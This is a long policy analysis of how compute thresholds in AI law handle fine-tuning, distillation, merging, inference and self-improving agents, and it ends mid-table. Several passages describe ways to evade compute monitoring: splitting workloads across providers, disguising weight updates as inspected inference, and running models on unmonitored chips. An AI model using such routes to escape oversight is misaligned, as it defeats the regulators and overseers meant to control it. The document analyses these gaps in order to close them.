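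Even a label that names the parent model may not record how it was modified. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for the modification method were empty. The method gives a rough idea of how much compute the modification used. Quantizing a model or averaging two models takes very little, while fine-tuning has ranged from about 10^18 operations for s1 to perhaps 10^23 for R1.

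Ajibode and colleagues trained software to predict the missing entries from a model's tags and its configuration file, which lists the settings needed to rebuild the network. Derived models tend to lose general settings and gain ones for a particular task. Filling in the missing entries raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning became the most common pattern. These predictions are useful for mapping the field but would be weak evidence that a particular company had crossed a legal threshold.

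Records also get worse from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that about two-thirds of models have a model card, the page that describes a model. A descendant's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

A company could write a license that required anyone who modified its model to report their compute, but many modifiers would probably ignore it. In 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the descendant had a different license from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's license for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When people change the license on a Gemma descendant, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of Google's agreement. Jewitt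 and colleagues also found that 95.8 percent of the permissively licensed models they checked lacked the license text that those licenses require people to include.

### Adding up a family

For a straight line of descent, the cumulative sum is simple. If the original training took C₀ operations and n later modifications took m₁ to mₙ, then:

- cumulative compute = C₀ + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

If any of these figures is missing, the sum is only a minimum. Merging and distillation cause further problems, even when every figure is known. Suppose a family consists of these five models:

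| Model | How developers made it | New operations |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trained from scratch | 6 × 10^24 |
| B | Fine-tuned from A | 1 × 10^24 |
| C | Fine-tuned from A by another company | 2 × 10^24 |
| M | Averaged the weights of B and C | Almost none |
| S | Trained from scratch, then on M's answers | 1 × 10^24, then 2 × 10^22 |

Generating M's answers took another 5 × 10^22 operations.

Counting each training run once gives M a total of 9 × 10^24, which is under the European threshold. Adding B's total of 7 × 10^24 to C's total of 8 × 10^24 gives 1.5 × 10^25, well over the threshold, because it counts A's training twice. This double counting would be common, because averaging usually works only for models that share a base. Models trained from different random starting points arrange what they learn differently, so their average is usually useless.

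Even the correct sum is hard to interpret. Scaling laws describe a single model trained for longer, and they don't predict what happens when someone averages two branches. M could be worse than either B or C despite its higher total.

For S, the result depends on how much of the teacher's history the rule includes.

| What the rule counts | Total for S |
|---|---|
| S's own training | 1.02 × 10^24 |
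| S's own training and the generation of M's answers | 1.07 × 10^24 |
| All of that and the training behind M, with each run counted once | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| The same, with A counted twice | 1.61 × 10^25 |

S crosses the European threshold only if the rule counts its teacher's training, and a base-model label wouldn't help a regulator find that teacher. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) illustrates Hugging Face's metadata with a real model, Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose listed base is Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Its developer, Arcee AI, describes it as distilled from Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 50 times as much compute to train as the 8-billion-parameter model. Someone who followed only the label would miss nearly all of the training compute in the model's ancestry.

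Counting a teacher's compute can lead to double counting when a model teaches itself. In Ord's cycle of amplification and distillation, each new model can inherit the previous model's compute twice, once from its starting point and once from its teacher. If a rule adds both totals, the sum doubles every round. Qwen2.5-32B would go from 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to 7 × 10^24 in the first round and 1.4 × 10^25 in the second, crossing the European threshold. If each run were counted once, the loop described earlier would take about 100 rounds to cross it.

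### What a developer should count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules for this kind of bookkeeping:

1. Count everything the developer spends on a project, including abandoned branches and teacher models.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data.
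4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemized report that others can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly.

They want to count the whole project because a developer could otherwise shift work into whatever the rule exempts. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from an R1 model. DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for V3 did not include the R1 model, and they conclude that the true cost was "much greater".

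DeepSeek later published costs for R1 that were about 5 percent of V3's. This makes the example look weaker, though the costs may not cover the particular R1 model used to train V3. R1 also started from V3's base model, so adding R1's whole ancestry to V3's total would count that base model twice.

The exemption for open resources matters most for modified models. A company that downloads Llama 3.1-405B and fine-tunes it would count only the compute for its own fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues give two reasons for the exemption. The first is that records of open models are so inconsistent that it will often be impossible to find out what went into them. The second, which would hold even with better records, is that anyone can already use what is freely available.

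The resulting figure measures the compute one developer used, which can be far less than the cumulative compute behind the model. In the earlier chain of eight companies that took a model past 10^25, each would report only its own 9 × 10^23 operations. Casper and colleagues try to prevent deliberate splitting. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer, and a regulator could make developers count anything they had openly released themselves in, for example, the previous six months. Unrelated companies that built on each other's work would still report separately. The paper doesn't settle how to treat further training of an open model already over a threshold, though it mentions SB 1047's separate fine-tuning threshold as one approach.

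The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, published its own guidance in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum recommends counting only end-to-end training, leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches, and letting the method vary with context. They agree with the Forum that some approximation is fine but argue that the other recommendations would let developers omit much of their work.

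The European Commission's rules for the 10^25 threshold differ from the paper's in almost the opposite direction on reused models.

| Computation | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training the developer's own teacher model | Count | Leave out |
| Original training of someone else's open-weight model | Leave out | Count |
| Abandoned experiments | Count | Leave out if only people learned from them |

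A company that downloaded B and C and averaged them would report 9 × 10^24 operations under the Commission's rules but almost none under the paper's. If a single company had made all five models, S's total would be 1.01 × 10^25 under the paper's rules but only 1.07 × 10^24 under the Commission's, assuming M's answers stayed private. The Commission's approach depends much more on tracing ancestry because it counts compute used by unrelated developers.

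### Finding a parent without a label

Researchers can often identify a model's parent from its weights. A language model contains many small processing units in a fixed order, and fine-tuning usually leaves each one recognizable and in its place. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. If most pairs occupy the same positions in both models, the models probably share an origin.

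The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing at least that much agreement between two models with independent origins. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models that shared the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, whose training added 750 billion tokens to that of its ancestor Llama 2, an increase of 37.5 percent. A second test also works on models with different designs, though it doesn't give exact p-values. It identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

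A regulator searching a large collection would need a p-value cutoff much stricter than the usual 5 percent. At 5 percent, comparing one model with 1.86 million unrelated models would produce about 93,000 false matches. A stricter cutoff should be workable because the p-values for related models were extremely small.

When a company sells access to a model without publishing the weights, investigators have only its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this case:

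1. Give the suspected parent and descendant the same random prompts, and record the next token each produces.
2. Calculate the share of prompts on which they agree.
3. Do the same for the suspected descendant and a set of unrelated control models.
4. Report a match only if the suspected parent agrees with the descendant significantly more often than every control model does.

On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, the test used 3,000 prompts per model and found 80 to 90 percent of the true parent-child pairs. Of the matches it reported, 90 to 95 percent were correct. With more prompts, it found more true pairs but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up similarities between unrelated models.

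Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four, picked at random, fewer than 10 percent of the matches were correct on the more varied benchmark. Two medical models may resemble each other simply because they learned from similar texts, so the controls need to include models of the same kind. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1-405B, so the error rates may differ for models near the legal thresholds.

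Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that extensive further modification can weaken tests of this kind. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found this problem in some methods that compare weights.

Distillation is a more basic limit. Zhu and colleagues treat a student as independent of its teacher because the two don't share weights. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared models' internal responses to 250 factual prompts to try to identify the bases of five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The correct base ranked first once and second four times (an average rank of 1.8), but these bases were the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had started from, not their teacher, R1. In the invented family, the same kind of search could match S with its own original version, but it wouldn't reveal that M had taught it.

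### A known parent and an unknown amount of training

Finding a model's parent gives a regulator at most the parent's training compute, which is the first term of the cumulative sum. Most of the tests are designed to recognize a descendant whether its fine-tuning was light or heavy, so their results are a poor measure of how much training came afterward.

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of one dataset and measured how similar each result's weights were to the original's. Three existing similarity measures stayed between 0.998 and 1.000 for all four models. Their own measure is based on the main directions in each block of weights, with emphasis on those that moved most. It fell from 0.976 with 10 percent of the data to 0.935 with 25 percent, 0.903 with 50 percent and 0.889 with all of it.

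This gives a rough idea of whether one model has changed more than another, but it can't be converted into a number of operations. Ten times the data lowered the score by only 0.087. The score also depends on the training method. When Chen and colleagues applied three methods to another model using the same data, each changed different parts of the weights by different amounts. Among official releases, the score was 0.823 for the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.184 for the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-4B. The second model clearly moved further from its base, but nobody could calculate from those scores how much compute Alibaba used.

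Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which helps explain why. The weights show where the car started and ended, but it may have taken a long detour. Most of the compute in a self-improvement loop can also go into work that leaves little trace in the final weights, such as training SEAL's 500 discarded models or generating the thousands of wrong answers that a filter removes.

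Zhu and colleagues' test can connect Llemma to Llama 2 after a modification large enough to exceed the EU's threshold of one-third of the original training compute, if both models have the same number of parameters. The test could give a similar result after a modification a hundred times smaller, so the Commission would still need a company's training records to tell whether it had exceeded the threshold.

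### Bills of materials and signed records

An AI bill of materials is meant to provide such records. It is a file in a standard format that lists what went into a model, including its data, license and parent models. Erfan and colleagues used an existing tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool then scored each file for completeness, with an average of 54.3 out of 100 and a high of 68.7.

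| Information | Share of files that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| License | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Energy use | 0.02% (19 files) |
| Description of the training | 0% |

The files had no separate field for training compute. Energy use could have provided a rough check on it, but almost nobody reported that either. The zero for training descriptions may be partly due to the tool, since Erfan and colleagues warn that its extraction limits can affect which fields appear. A better tool would find more, but not figures that developers never published.

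Bills of materials generated after release also depend on the developer's honesty. A digital signature would let users confirm who signed a record and that nobody had changed it since, but the signer could still have entered a false number. Erfan and colleagues mention several research tools that try to solve this by creating the record during training. AIBoMGen signs a bill of materials as training runs and includes details of the data and computing environment. Atlas and AICert go further by using protected hardware to attest to parts of the record. Erfan and colleagues don't measure how many developers use these tools, and the 97,940 bills they examined came from ordinary public pages.

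To calculate cumulative compute, such a record would need to list an identifier for every training run, the operations it used, and the models it started from or learned from. A regulator could then find all the runs behind a merged model, count each once, and include or exclude the compute of teacher models as the law required. The identifiers would have to stay with the model through every later modification, but license notices on Hugging Face are often lost when models are modified.

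For models already online, a regulator would have to estimate training compute. This often works for the original model in a family, because large developers tend to publish the parameter and training token counts needed for the 6ND formula. It works much less well for the model's descendants, because the people who fine-tuned them may never have recorded how many tokens they used.

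## Proposals to count post-training and inference compute

Better ancestry records would help regulators apply existing thresholds, but those thresholds would still leave out most of the compute used for cheap improvements. Several researchers have proposed ways to count more of it, ranging from small corrections to existing law to an international treaty.

### Correcting the thresholds for cheaper methods

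*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes keeping the existing thresholds but adjusting them for methods that save training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it while Executive Order 14110 was still in force and it was unclear whether the order counted fine-tuning. They recommended that the US count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. Developers would report crossing that threshold themselves, much as providers in Europe notify the Commission.

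The 15 percent comes from the Chinchilla study's data on pre-training. The losses in that data vary by about 1 percent by chance, so a model's loss has to fall by about 2 percent before one can be confident that it improved. If loss falls in proportion to C^−0.15, the compute required is:

- 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original

That is 14.4 percent more, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15.

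The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same 2 percent cut in loss would take about 50 percent more compute. The Chinchilla formula also includes a floor, a part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the 0.15 exponent applies only to the loss above it. For the Chinchilla model itself, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.94 and a floor of 1.69, so cutting the total by 2 percent would take roughly three times the compute.

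A more basic problem is that these figures describe longer pre-training on general text, which is a poor guide to the effects of targeted fine-tuning. The paper charts three model families that improved on benchmarks after fine-tuning with less than 10 percent of the original compute, and a footnote mentions a method that greatly improved a model with 0.1 to 1 percent. DeepSeek-R1, at 5 percent or less, would also have stayed under the threshold.

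The rule would change the outcome for few models. Fine-tuning that adds exactly 15 percent to a model's original training compute brings the total past 10^26 operations only if the original training took at least 8.7 × 10^25. The paper's example is a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which seems to be a mistake, because that model would need fine-tuning worth more than five times its original compute. The state laws now count later modifications of any size, so adding a 15 percent minimum would reduce the compute they count. The minimum might still help a court decide which modifications are "material" under SB 53.

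For other methods, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to match the compute saved.

| How the developer made the model | US threshold | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Learned from an existing model, as in distillation | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Enlarged from a smaller trained model | 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |

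The tenfold reduction for distillation is a rough compromise. In one cited experiment, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. In another, the student used 50 times less compute than its teacher. Several of the other cited examples give the reduction in model size, not in compute.

Under the lower European threshold, a $14 fine-tuning run would put s1 in the systemic-risk class and subject it to heavier rules, because Alibaba used 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, and s1 learned from Gemini's answers. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the same answers would stay out of that class, because its original training took only about 7.6 × 10^23 operations. The classification depends almost entirely on the size of the starting model rather than on what the fine-tuned model learned.

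As an alternative, they propose covering any student model whose teacher was over the threshold, however small the student is. This would work better for small models distilled from very large ones. It would still miss every model distilled from R1, which was below both thresholds, and a regulator would have to find out which model was the teacher.

Their rule for inference is the least developed. They write that a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 at inference, and that if a developer raises this to 10^15, the regulator should treat the model as if its training had taken 10^26. They call the increase in inference compute three orders of magnitude, but it is four. The baseline is also a problem because, by the 2N rule, 10^11 operations is roughly what a model of that size uses for a single token, so an ordinary 1,000-token answer would already be three orders of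 magnitude above normal.

A better baseline would fix that, but someone would still have to report how much inference people use. The developer of a closed model could do this, but the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't know how many answers other people generate with it. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that enforcement would be difficult for mathematics and coding, where extra inference can replace so much training that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of smaller models.

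### A lower line for reasoning models

Ord tentatively suggests a simpler rule that doesn't measure inference. It would cover every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that were post-trained to benefit from heavy inference. The developer would report its pre-training compute and whether it had done that kind of post-training.

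This avoids a problem that Ord sees in adding deployment inference to the total, because whether a model has learned to reason at length is a property of the model itself. Existing thresholds identify dangerous models, but a total that included inference would depend on how each user ran the model, so the same weights could start below the threshold and later exceed it through use.

Ord's lower threshold does well on the cases described so far. It would cover R1 and the olympiad-winning gpt-oss-120b, both of which the European threshold misses, but not the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It also would not apply to a scaffold that makes many attempts with an ordinary model, because the scaffold involves no additional post-training.

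s1 is the awkward case again, because its fine-tuning is the step that would bring Qwen2.5-32B over the line. In a sense that is the right answer, since the run is what let the model make use of longer reasoning. But it would give a handful of university researchers the duties that lawmakers designed for companies spending tens of millions of dollars.

Ord admits that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer bright lines. It would probably also get less selective with time. Most leading language models now learn to reason during post-training, so 10^24 would in practice become the main threshold for new models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organizations with a model above that level, and there must be more now.

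### A treaty that limits post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, would set much lower limits. Its draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the US and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Ruiloba Portilla, who tested the plan against data on inference, lists a third limit, a ban on post-training above 10^23 operations.

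*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set compute limits, and only this proposal gives a figure for post-training. The other three would allow total training compute of up to 10^25 or 10^27. A separate post-training limit matters most for models that were public before the treaty, because nobody can recall their weights.

The table shows how the limits would apply to earlier examples, assuming that the monitored range includes post-training.

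| Activity | Operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| s1's fine-tuning | 4.5 × 10^18 | Free |
| Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5-32B | 2.5 × 10^21 | Free |
| R1's training, lower estimate | 3 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| R1's training, higher estimate | 1.7 × 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch | 3.3 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

A fine-tuning run of 10^19 operations uses a thousandth of the compute at which monitoring starts. A large reinforcement-learning run like R1's is close enough to the post-training limit that its legality depends on how chip-hours are converted into operations. Distilling an existing model like R1 into a smaller one requires no permission.

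The draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips inside these facilities and would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones, so the draft doesn't rely on developers to report honestly.

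Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At their rated speed, 16 such chips perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^23 in about ten weeks. Real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long. A patient group could therefore exceed the post-training limit on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, although this would break the rules.

Training is also hard to distinguish from inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning is inference, so a developer could use 95 percent of its compute to generate a model's attempts under inspection and secretly use the other 5 percent to update the weights. In the amplification loop described earlier, weight updates took only 1.5 percent of the operations.

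Scher and colleagues expect algorithms to keep improving under any compute limit, so their draft treaty also restricts research that would advance frontier AI. That restriction might apply to a self-improving scaffold, which uses no training compute. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

### A ledger of everything a company computes

A company could instead disclose all the compute it uses and what it uses it for. Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to do this as a first step toward slowing down, as they describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database of every job on its chips. It would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

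The database would sort jobs into research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. "Own use" includes coding agents, evaluations and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the chip type and who ran the job. Inference entries would also record the model, the number of tokens, whether the output was later used in training and, usually, the transcript.

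Staff and AI classifiers would then decide which jobs were "capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen define this broadly as anything that helps make models more capable, including experiments, data generation and the inference behind them. In their invented example, a company's compute divides up like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
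| Idle chips | 7% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Customer inference that later feeds into training | 2% |

Companies can already produce rough figures of this kind. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing breaks down a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, most of which went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

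For self-improvement inside a company, the ledger is much better than a training threshold. If a company ran the amplification loop, the ledger would list the inference used to write the solutions next to the training that used them, and nobody would have to argue about whether that inference counted as training. The entries would also link each research job to the AI agent that started it. An auditor could follow those links from a model to the experiments it ran and then to the model they produced, using a record that none of the other proposals would create.

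Dean and Larsen would use the ledger to enforce a 15 percent cap on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any plan for slowing AI needs such a ledger, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, if a rule delayed the internal use of a new model, the obvious way to cheat would be to run the model on unmonitored chips.

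The database would include cheap improvements, but they would be too small to notice in the published totals. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 search would be about 0.0002 percent of Anthropic's half-year bill, and R1's $294,000 about 0.003 percent. Dean and Larsen also propose that each company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, but projects that used more compute would be more likely to be selected, so a small project would almost never be included.

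Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that take little computation as negligible. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than miss something that speeds up progress. Both choices make sense for a rule meant to slow down a large company, whose progress depends mostly on large experiments, but less sense for finding a small change that has a large effect.

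The other weakness is cheating. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, then on $8.9 billion of compute the error would be $534 million, enough to pay for seven training runs of 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using outside chips and misclassifying research. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them somewhere with real penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

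The ledger is also limited to the company's own chips. When an outsider runs a self-improving agent through Anthropic's paid service, Anthropic would list the compute under serving customers. Google would have listed the Gemini answers used to train s1 the same way. If the outsider downloads an open-weight model and rents chips elsewhere, the compute would not appear in any AI company's ledger.

### Whether anyone can meter inference

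Outside the large AI companies, the firms that run models for customers are best placed to measure compute. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen are based on technology already in commercial use.

The fifteen include the methods needed for counting. Providers bill by the token, so they meter the tokens in every request. They also count reasoning tokens separately and know which account sent the request. Because a provider knows its model's size, it could use the 2N rule to convert a customer's bill into an approximate number of operations. Most of the less developed methods are ones a regulator would need if it didn't trust the provider. Ansari estimates that secure hardware that proves which model ran is perhaps two or three years from wide use. Mathematical proofs of each computation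 are still too slow for large models.

Ansari makes clear that "in commercial use" means only that the technology exists, which is little evidence of how well it would work against someone trying to evade it. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty methods adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, three against a state, and none against a state that runs models on its own machines. These are mostly one person's judgments, though a second rater checked seven of the methods and agreed on five.

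Even if the provider cooperates and the count is accurate, the count doesn't show what the customer was doing. For example, a rule might flag any account that uses more than 10^22 operations of inference in a month, or about 12 billion tokens on a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B. A company that handles six million customer-service chats a month, at 2,000 tokens each, would reach that limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's entire 80-round search would not, because it used at most about 6 × 10^21 operations by the earlier estimate. A limit low enough to flag the search would also flag many more customer-service accounts.

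Any fixed limit would also go out of date. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and expects the inference compute needed to fall similarly.

The provider would have to look at the requests to tell a self-improvement loop from a call center. An agent that keeps editing its own code and rerunning the same benchmark should be fairly easy to recognize from its transcripts. But Ansari compares such monitoring to surveillance of people's communications and says it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow it. Commercial practice is also an obstacle, since OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Dean and Larsen's ledger also leaves out those customers' transcripts.

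Inference is harder to meter when customers rent chips and run their own copy of a model, because the cloud company can see how many chips they used and for how long, but not necessarily any tokens. This is less of a problem for training, where a few customers rent thousands of chips for months. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied developers who split up their workloads to stay under a compute threshold, and concluded that cloud providers could probably detect it. Detection would presumably be harder if the customer divided the work among several providers that don't share records. Inference is also easier to split up than training, since separate attempts at a problem can run without exchanging data.

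Some networks divide a single request among many people's computers, so no operator sees all of it. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, there is no operator. Ansari finds no shared way to monitor such use and falls back on controlling the chips.

This is probably the most important gap for self-improvement. Liu and colleagues needed only eight H100s and 40 hours to produce the Mendel Gödel Machine's large gain with a small open-weight model. At the 2025 price, those chips would cost about $250,000, and the MIRI draft would let anyone keep twice as many without telling an inspector.

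## Regulating agent systems and companies instead of model weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its scaffold over 80 rounds without changing its model's weights, so a law that applies to weights would treat it the same at the end as at the start, even if regulators counted compute carefully. SB 1047, which never became law, would have made the developer of a covered model responsible for copies combined with other software. Lawmakers could regulate the whole agent, or the company that builds it, instead of the weights.

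### Where the model ends and the system begins

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A model is an essential part of a system but becomes one only with further components, such as a user interface. The Act defines general-purpose models but not "AI model", which leaves the boundary between models and systems vague.

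*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers and more than 80 legal, technical and policy documents. It proposes that, for today's neural networks, the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and everything else belongs to the system.

| Part of an agent | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Weights | Model |
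| LoRA adapter | Model |
| Standing instructions to the model | System |
| Memory, tools and searchable documents | System |
| Filters on inputs or outputs | Usually system, but sometimes model if they have trained parameters |

Under this test, everything the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote is part of the system, and the adapters SEAL trained on its own notes are part of the model. If an agent improved itself in both ways at once, different rules would apply to the two parts of that improvement.

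Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that parts of their system had led the model to produce the material.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats an agent as a system that typically contains at least one general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and the rules for models can both apply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had warned that the definition of a system may not capture what agents do autonomously.

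### What the publisher of a self-modifying agent would owe

Suppose a programmer downloads Qwen2.5-32B, builds a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, and publishes the code in Europe under a free license. The programmer has no duties as a model provider, because the one-third rule counts only training compute and the agent uses none. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, those duties stay with the upstream provider, in this case Alibaba.

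Under an exception in the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, anyone who builds it into a system and puts that system on the EU market counts as the model's provider. A programmer could therefore take on a model provider's duties without training anything.

Most duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, and systems intended for eight sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice. A coding agent is normally not high-risk. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when it drafted the Act, that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* adds that the Act exempts freely licensed systems unless they are high-risk or fall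 under the rules on banned practices or transparency. The programmer might have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but little more.

An agent that can do almost anything is harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible.

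| What someone does with the agent | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Publishes it free, for programming only | Transparency duties at most |
| Runs it privately so that it improves its own code | No duties because of the self-improvement |
| Has it fine-tune Qwen as well | No model duties up to one-third of Qwen's training compute |
| Offers it as a general assistant without excluding high-risk uses | High-risk duties, from December 2027 |
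| Takes the published agent and has it rank job applicants | That person becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

In the last case, recent amendments require the original programmer to help the new provider with documentation and access for testing. The programmer is exempt if they had already clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.

An agent's self-modification matters legally only if the agent is high-risk. According to the European Commission, a system's evolution has no legal consequences in principle, but the provider of a high-risk system must anticipate changes, and a substantial change may require a new assessment of whether the system complies. An agent that rewrote itself 80 times might need many new assessments or none, depending on how well its provider had predicted the edits. The provider must also obtain the model's technical documentation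 and plan around the model's known limits, though that documentation may not exist because of the open-source exemption.

A more basic problem is that these rules depend on what an agent is for, while self-improvement changes what it can do. If the coding agent became very good at finding security flaws, its intended purpose would still be programming. Misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee does not in itself count as an intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), so the agent could become a capable hacking tool without entering a stricter class.

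The Act does deal with scaffolds indirectly when the model inside is in the systemic-risk class. Under its voluntary code of practice, providers of those models test them with tools and scaffolds and look specifically at risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. This would help with an agent built on Llama 3.1-405B, but not with one built on Qwen2.5-32B or DeepSeek-V3, which were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that no model provider can fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of agent design, tools and surroundings.

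### Gains that don't come from the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case against relying on rules about models. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. They argue that testing a model before release can no longer show developers everything it might do, because too much of the improvement comes afterward. They call these later improvements "non-model gains" and divide them into three kinds.

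Inference gains come from using more compute when the model runs. With one such method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gains come from additions such as tools and scaffolds. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complicated scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a hacking campaign. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, so they draw the line between model and system differently from the law.

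Asset gains come from things the original developer didn't have, such as classified data or specialized hardware. The paper cites research in which specialized data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

The Qwen result is the best evidence here for what a small group could do, since anyone can run a model of that size. Big Sleep and the hacking campaign show how much scaffolds matter, but a large company built the first scaffold and a state-backed group built the second, both around strong models. Small groups also rarely have classified data.

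Goemans and colleagues propose four kinds of governance to supplement rules for models. None would reliably reach a small group that improves a public model on its own chips.

| Approach | What it involves | Reach over such a group |
|---|---|---|
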